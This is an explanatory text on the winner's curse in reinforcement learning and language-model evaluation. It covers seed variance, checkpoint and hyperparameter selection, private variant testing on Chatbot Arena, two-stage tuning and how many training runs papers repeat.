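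The gain from reinforcement learning in that study was about 5 points on the core tests, so run-to-run luck is unlikely to explain it. Some winner's curse is still possible, because the researchers had tried several sources of training tasks and used the best-scoring one for all three runs. If ten sources were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, picking the best would add about 1.5 points by chance.

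The Greek study had a very different result, with its three seeds scoring 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the variation from training at roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, which comes from which 1,000 questions happen to be in the test. The model always output its most likely next word, so its answers added no random variation.

The team spent several weeks trying to improve the score with better data, and built five more sets of training examples, before changing only the seed. That moved the score by more than any of their improvements had. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5, barely above the scores from two of the three seeds and slightly below the original model's 77.2.

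Two of the scores are similar and one is low, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and it did much worse on logic. A developer who trained three models and kept the best would have avoided this failure. All three models learned to reason in Greek, so the seed affected accuracy but not the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

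The studies disagree less than the table suggests, because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. If scores follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. The true value could therefore be 5 where a study measured 0.9, and 2.5 where a study measured 4.4. Three runs can also easily miss an occasional failure.

Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about four runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.9 points, and about 100 if it is 5 points, the figure Verma (2026) gives in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma withdrew one of the book's earlier claims, that training with compressed 4-bit numbers does not reduce quality, because it was based on a single seed.

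The standard deviation between runs also affects best-of-n selection. If tests are precise, keeping the best of three runs gains about 0.8 points when the standard deviation is 0.9, and 3.7 points when it is 4.4. The population-based training study on language models found a gain between these two, 2.6 points for the best of eight runs.

### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used runs of up to 16,000 hours on a graphics processor to compare training recipes. They fitted each run's progress with an S-shaped curve:

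R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here R is the share of problems solved after computing C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times independently, and the values of A, the curve's ceiling, fell within a margin of ±0.02, or 2 percentage points. They used this margin to judge whether two recipes really differed. Each measurement on the curve averages 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, so chance variation in the answers accounts for less than half a percentage point. Most of the margin must come from chance variation between training runs and from the uncertainty of extrapolating the curve. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a difference far larger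 than the margin.

Khatri and colleagues chose the best option for each part of the recipe in turn, a kind of search that can accumulate lucky results. They then checked the finished recipe by reversing one choice at a time and retraining. Most reversals barely changed the ceiling, including the one that restored less precise arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the parts of the recipe compensate for one another, but a winner's curse would produce much the same pattern for choices whose original advantage was small.

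Their largest run took 100,000 hours, and they did it only once. Instead of repeating it, they fitted the curve to the first half of the run and checked that it predicted the second half. At this scale, researchers don't have several finished runs to choose from, so they select earlier, among recipes tried in smaller experiments, or later, among checkpoints from the single run.

### Choosing a saved version

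Verma describes choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) for a model that answers questions with the help of a search tool. On about 36 questions from each of two collections, the chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7%. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

The drop of 11 points in the first collection is about 1.3 standard errors of a 36-question test. That is the average overstatement from picking the best of six or seven equally good checkpoints, so selection alone could explain the drop. Verma now uses 500 questions to choose checkpoints, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. But two 500-question evaluations of the checkpoint Verma considers best gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is far too large to be explained by chance in the questions, and Verma has not found the reason for it.

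Choosing a checkpoint by its score can still beat taking the last one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* compares the two rules for models trained by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The checkpoint with the best score on a set of proxy tests scored higher than the final one on separate tests in all five subjects, by 2.3 points on average. In mathematics, it still scored lower than the model before training (61.0% against 65.3%). For models trained by OpenAI's Codex, the final checkpoint also had the best proxy score, so both rules chose the same checkpoint.

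Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the language model developer Cohere, write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that before a release, developers very commonly have several candidates with similar overall scores and different strengths. They say the choice is usually a compromise between many tests, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can decide it.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

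They studied the leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

Developers could also enter unreleased models under invented names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,900 of these contests and asked the models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they didn't release, so they could test many and publish only the best, which is best-of-n selection with an undisclosed n.

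Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. Their paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary in the paper gives about 100 points from testing ten. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, these gains imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points respectively. The result depends almost entirely on this assumed spread. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, makes the same objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, calling the chosen variance arbitrary.

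The simulated gain is also partly real and partly luck, because the variants differ in their true scores. If the total standard deviation is 27 points and the noise from a limited number of votes has a standard deviation of 10, the formulas for the winner's curse imply that about 43 of the 50 points are a real advantage of the chosen variant and the other 7 would disappear with fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

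LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because ordinary noise creates a winner's curse. The margins were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and a developer who published the higher score from two identical copies would overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. With 27 identical copies, the average overstatement would be about 22 points.

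According to LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes inflates the winning score by about 11 points, and this inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. How fast it shrinks depends on how the site uses the old votes. If the score pools all votes equally, 2,000 new votes cut the inflation from 11 points to 6.6, and 3,000 cut it to 5.5. A score based only on new votes would not have this bias. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

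LMArena also argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is largely right for someone who will use the released model. But the ranking can mislead a reader who wants to know which company generally builds better models, because one company's entry may be the best of 27 variants and another's the only one it tested. In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a model family with a lower average overtook a better family in this way. New votes would not correct that ranking if the chosen variant really is better.

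LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree about how unequal developers' access to private testing was. LMArena says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories in their sample, and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was available. They want the site to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. With every score public, readers could see how many variants a developer tested to get its top score, and estimate what another developer would have scored with the same number.

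## What the cases share, and which evaluation protocol corrects which error

The six cases differ mainly in what someone was choosing and in how much of the winner's lead was real.

| Case | What someone selected | Candidates | Luck at work | Fresh test of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C's learning curves | Five runs per game to average | 50 | Training luck, mixed with tuning of the learning rate | No |
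| Identical TRPO runs on HalfCheetah | Nothing (random groups) | 10 | Training luck | Not needed |
| One trained Atari policy | The policy with the highest average or single score | 10 | Evaluation luck, enlarged by behavioural variance | Not under the usual rules |
| Population-based training | Agents to copy, then one to keep | 10 to 80 | Training luck, which copying spreads, and evaluation luck in the final choice | New scores every round, but none after the final choice |
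| MAP-Elites | One policy per cell | Every policy that lands in the cell | Evaluation luck, enlarged by behavioural variance | No, though later methods retest |
| Private variants on Chatbot Arena | One model to release | Up to 27 | Real differences between variants, plus luck in the votes | New votes arrive, but old ones may still count |

In most of these cases, the score used to make the choice was also the only estimate of how good the choice was. The HalfCheetah experiment involved no selection, but if a researcher had kept only the best five of its ten identically configured runs, the algorithm would have seemed much better.

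### Which test answers which question

Clary and colleagues list three standard corrections for choosing among trained policies: retesting the highest scorer on new episodes, applying a Bonferroni adjustment, and cross-validating, which means choosing a policy on one part of the scores and measuring it on the rest. All three apply to saved policies, so a claim about the training method needs new training runs. Some errors need other corrections.

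| Error | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's score is too high | Fresh evaluation | The same choice, good or bad |
| Readers take a lucky run for the method's usual result | Fresh seeds | No information about the saved policy |
| One side of a comparison had more tries | Equal budgets, or expected-best curves | Evaluation luck in the scores |
| Noise decided the choice | Longer tests before choosing, or shrinkage | Some chance of a wrong choice |
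| The winner is erratic | Lower-bound or CVaR selection | Failures too rare to appear in the test |

A fresh evaluation or fresh seeds do not make the choice itself less risky. A poor retest score helps only if the developer is willing to choose again, and the retest scores then become selection scores. If the developer retests five finalists and keeps the best, that policy's retest score is again too high, though by less than before.

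The distinction between a policy and a method also settles an apparent disagreement about seeds. Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter to get a good model to use. Patterson and colleagues, who are writing about comparisons between algorithms, insist that the seed is not a tuneable hyperparameter.

A rerun of an experiment from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC shows how much seed selection can change a comparison. The original curves for HalfCheetah came from five runs, with a band shaded from the worst to the best. With 30 runs and the published settings, SAC's average was lower and the band wider. The average matched the original after the addition of an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the code but not in the paper. The band came close to the original only when the best 5 of 30 seeds were kept. This is weak evidence that the original researchers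 picked their seeds, because a band from worst to best widens with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it covers about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. Tuning the rival algorithm, DDPG, mattered more. Without the random opening phase for either algorithm, a properly tuned DDPG did about as well as SAC and probably better.

### Two-stage tuning

The winner's curse also affects hyperparameter settings, which researchers typically judge by the average of a few runs each. The usual remedy is *two-stage tuning*. The researcher first trains every setting with a few seeds and picks the one with the best average, then trains that setting again with new seeds, usually many more, and reports only the new runs.

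Some recent papers use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports tuning with 4 seeds and a final evaluation with 10 new ones, and *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) lists 10 tuning seeds and 30 evaluation seeds. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tuning seeds start at 100,000 so that they can't overlap with the others.

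In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models write new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the highest scorer becomes the champion. On re-evaluation, the champions scored lower than at selection on seven of nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale, and higher on the other two. The paper reports these corrected scores. It also describes a case where too few fresh seeds made a champion look worse than it was. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, each run either succeeds with a score near −130 or fails with exactly −200. The first test used three seeds, two of which failed, and the average was −178.6. With ten seeds, eight succeeded and the average was −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, three seeds will include at least two failures about 10% of the time.

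Patterson and colleagues call the two-stage method a reasonable place to start and much better than tuning by hand, but they object that it discards all the first-stage runs and ignores the uncertainty in the choice. Suppose there are 20 settings with τ = 10, and the first stage measures each with an error of s = 10. On average, the chosen setting will be 13.2 points better than the average setting, while the best of the 20 will be 18.7 points better. A longer second stage only measures the 13.2 more precisely. A researcher who presents the result as the best the algorithm can do will therefore underestimate that best by 5.5 points on average, with a margin of error that may be far too narrow to include the right answer.

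*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated experiments. In each, hyperparameters were chosen on two of six environments and then evaluated on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more between experiments when the hyperparameters were chosen using 3 seeds than with 100. Both versions used 250 seeds for the final evaluation, so the extra variation must have come from the choice of hyperparameters.

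To measure this uncertainty directly, a researcher could repeat the whole procedure M times with new seeds, which takes H × N × M runs for H settings with N runs each. Patterson and colleagues propose *bootstrapped two-stage tuning*, which requires only H × N training runs. The researcher trains each setting N times, say ten, then draws N runs with replacement from each setting's results, averages each setting's draw, and records the highest average. After repeating the drawing step many times, the researcher reports the mean and spread of the recorded values.

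The spread reflects the uncertainty in the choice, but the mean is still too high. Each redrawn average scatters around the observed one, so the highest redrawn average is, on average, at least as high as the highest observed average, which was already inflated. If 20 settings are equally good and s = 10, the highest observed average is about 19 points too high, and the bootstrapped mean is about 26 points too high. Scoring each repetition's winning setting only on the runs left out of that draw, about a third of them, would fix this because those runs played no part in the choice.

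### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured how far tuned scores fall on new seeds. In one task, Acrobot, a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible, within a limit of 500. They tuned PPO with several automatic search methods and tested each chosen setting on ten new seeds. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB starts with short training runs and continues only the promising ones. The table gives the average number of steps, so lower is better.

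| Tuning seeds per setting | Random search, tuning | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

The results for random search look like an ordinary winner's curse. With one tuning seed, the chosen setting takes 59 more steps on new seeds than on the tuning seed, but the gap disappears with ten tuning seeds.

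Luck alone can hardly explain DEHB's much larger gap, which Eimer and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the tuning seeds. If a successful run takes about 80 steps and a failed one 500, an average of 465 means that more than nine in ten test runs failed. A setting that fails so often would almost never succeed on all five tuning seeds, so something else probably differed between tuning and testing.

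Using more tuning seeds did not always help. On a swinging-pendulum task, all three search methods found worse settings with five seeds than with three. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. They recommend reporting both the tuning seeds and the test seeds, and giving the new algorithm and its baselines the same tuning budget. Comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with a baseline's score on new seeds is unfair, and readers can't detect this comparison if the paper doesn't list the seeds.

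The last step of tuning, choosing among the best settings, is the most exposed to luck. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers up to 200 hyperparameter settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. Across all settings, hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds, but among the best quarter of settings the two caused about the same amount. A researcher who picks the top setting is therefore partly picking a lucky run. For their later experiments, the researchers used the setting at the 95th percentile and trained with five seeds.

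In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, selecting on the test data may do little harm. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and selected among them using either a separate validation set or the test set. On the two image tasks, both methods led to the same model over 40% of the time. Selecting on the test set raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but for 20 of 24 combinations of network and task the average rise was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. The ranking of the networks barely changed when models for every network were selected on the test set.

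The comparison with the standard deviation makes the bias look a little less serious than it is, because averaging over 30 repetitions reduces noise but not bias. Fregonara and colleagues warn that comparing a network tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data favours the first. The A3C curves have the same fault, since only one side had its best runs selected. Fregonara and colleagues' results also don't carry over easily to reinforcement learning, where a setting that works on one seed may fail outright on the next.

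### Making the tuning part of the algorithm

Scott Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object to tuning first and testing afterwards. (This is not the Jordan who trained 60,000 image classifiers.) Their extreme example is an algorithm that treats every weight of the policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would then do all the learning, and the algorithm would look perfect from the first test episode. Ordinary tuning has the same effect to a lesser degree. It supplies information about the task, such as how much exploration it needs, but the final score doesn't account for the tuning needed to obtain it.

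They also object that the margin of error covers only the final runs. Another researcher who repeats the tuning may choose a different setting and get a result well outside that margin.

Repeating the tuning for every measurement would solve this, but T measurements with N tuning runs each take T × N runs. Jordan and colleagues instead propose testing only *complete* algorithms, which need no settings from the user. An ordinary algorithm becomes complete if each run draws its hyperparameters at random from a stated range. Every run is then an independent measurement that the researcher can use. The 50 A3C runs on each game used random learning rates, so they were 50 such measurements before Mnih and colleagues kept the best five.

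Averaging performance over a range of hyperparameter settings measures how well an algorithm works for someone who can't tune it, for example on a robot where a bad setting could break something. It is a harsh test for an algorithm that people will always tune, because the average includes settings no one would use. The result also depends on the range, which the researcher has to choose.

### Dividing a fixed budget

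A developer with a fixed number of test episodes must divide them between choosing a policy and measuring the winner. Suppose the developer has 20 policies and 1,000 episodes. The policies' true mean returns have a standard deviation of τ = 10, and each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 100 across episodes.

If the developer uses every episode for selection, each policy gets 50 episodes and its average score has a standard error of s = 14.1. By the winner's curse formulas, the winner's true mean is in expectation 10.8 points above the average policy's, but its score overstates that true mean by 21.6 points. The developer can instead hold back some episodes to evaluate the winner afresh.

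| Episodes held back | Selection episodes per policy | True gain | Standard error of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10.8 | No retest |
| 200 | 40 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 25 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

Holding back 500 episodes for a retest lowers the selected policy's true performance by 2.4 points but gives an unbiased estimate of it, with a standard error of 4.5. The retest is worthwhile when a decision depends on that estimate, such as whether to replace a policy already in use, but wasteful if the developer will deploy the winner whatever its score.

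Shrinkage estimates the winner's true advantage without a retest. When the developer spends all 1,000 episodes on selection, the top score is 32.3 points above average and a third of that is real, so the estimate is 10.8, with a standard error of 8.2. This requires knowing τ, which cross-validation does not. In cross-validation, the developer chooses the winner on 40 episodes per policy and scores it on the remaining ten, and does this five times, leaving out a different ten each time. The result averages 10.0, which is the gain from choosing with 40 episodes and slightly understates the 10.8 from using all 50. But its standard error is roughly 14, so it is of little use for a single choice.

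### Dropping weak candidates early

Giving every policy the same number of test episodes wastes many of them on policies that clearly won't win. *Sequential halving* splits the budget into rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. *Racing* tests all candidates side by side and drops each one as soon as its score is convincingly below the leader's.

Even a crude version helps. Suppose the developer tests all 20 policies for 25 episodes each, gives the best five another 100 each, and picks the highest average over all 125. This still takes 1,000 episodes, but the true gain rises from 10.8 points under equal testing to about 12.8, and the overstatement falls from 21.6 points to about 10. The developer could also run 15 episodes for every policy and 40 more for the best five, which leaves 500 for a retest. The true gain is then about 10.3 points, nearly as much as when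 equal testing uses the whole budget, and the retest has a standard error of 4.5 points.

Dropping half the policies at a time also guards against selecting a gambler better than retesting only the top few does. If ten steady policies and ten gamblers are each tested for ten episodes, the top ten include about four gamblers and six steady policies on average. As the tests get longer, the gamblers' scores fall towards 9, and there are still steady policies left to select instead.

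Applying these methods to unfinished training runs is riskier, because a run that starts slowly may end up best. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a search with 250 trials per algorithm, each lasting up to five million steps. The policy plays 100 test episodes every million steps, and from the second test onwards the software can stop a trial that scores below the median of earlier trials at the same stage. Eimer and colleagues found that good settings tend to learn quickly and bad ones to fail early, which supports this kind of rule. But they also found large differences between seeds of the same setting during training, so a rule based on one seed will sometimes stop a good setting. In the population-based training results on Walker2D, the early leaders stalled, which could also happen in longer runs.

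A researcher comparing algorithms can save training runs in a similar way. The lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* describe AdaStop as adding one seed at a time until the difference between algorithms is established. Such a method needs a stricter threshold than an ordinary test. Someone who checks for significance at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between identical algorithms about 14% of the time.

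### Whether researchers can afford it

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that sound benchmark comparisons usually need more computing than researchers have. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the true performance. They then drew simulated experiments of various sizes and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true values. Depending on how they weighted the tasks, 95% bootstrap intervals needed between 10 and 100 seeds per algorithm and task to be reliable. The weightings that needed the fewest seeds gave intervals too wide to separate the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds, and that identifying the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more unless it performs best on every task. Widely cited papers have used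 one to five seeds, so using 100 would take at least 20 times as much computing.

The same calculation applies to language models. Verma calculates that if scores vary by 5 points between runs, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and confirming a 3-point gain takes 44. Verma admits that most of the 2-point gains in the book's own project did not meet this standard.

Many comparisons need fewer than the 100 seeds demanded by Jordan and colleagues, who wanted every interval for eight algorithms to be right at once and allowed for 112 combinations of algorithm and task. A researcher who compares two algorithms with a large difference between them needs far fewer runs, and pooling many games with the interquartile mean reduces the number of runs needed per game. According to the lecture slides that describe AdaStop, 15 seeds are generally enough.

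Faster simulators also make it practical to run more seeds. *CRAX* (2026) introduces a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning and includes 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, with 500 million steps per run. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. For an interval based on the t-test, going from 5 seeds to 20 should cut the half-width from 22% to about 8%, so the extra seeds are more useful than the paper suggests when it concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. The paper also warns that a task can look settled with few seeds when it is not.

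Better tuning methods also save training runs. On three Procgen games, Eimer and colleagues' DEHB searches used at most 64 runs and on average ranked above hand-tuned settings that had taken 810. The compute saved could be used to run many fresh seeds.

Jordan and colleagues prefer what they call scientific testing, in which a researcher runs a controlled experiment on how an algorithm works. The experiment might test whether an exploration method improves the policy everywhere in a maze or only along the usual route. A researcher who can do only one training run can pause it, try different exploration methods for a short time from the same saved state, and compare the results. Similarly, Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and they consider a smaller experiment done properly better than a large one with too few runs.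 This advice is reasonable for researchers who want to understand algorithms, but it doesn't help a developer who has to deploy one of several expensive policies. That developer can still use a fresh evaluation, which needs no further training.

### How often papers repeat their runs

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security. They included only papers from highly ranked venues or with more than ten citations a year. Of the 66 papers, 38 (58%) did not discuss repeated training runs or the variance between runs, 6 did so partly, and 22 (a third) analysed several runs properly. Twenty-one papers gave no hyperparameters, so nobody could repeat the training with fresh seeds.

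These figures come from one application area, and McFadden and colleagues did not count how many papers kept tuning seeds and test seeds apart. Eimer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reinforcement-learning papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning or testing. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, but they counted types of experiment, finding benchmark comparisons in 131 papers and scientific tests in 51.

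Even careful researchers can read too much into repeated runs. In their own case study, McFadden and colleagues gave a website-attacking agent a more detailed representation of the attack code it was building, and the share of vulnerabilities it found rose from 75% to 85%, with 20 runs per version. They call the improvement significant, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (59% to 91% and 77% to 94%), and the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.
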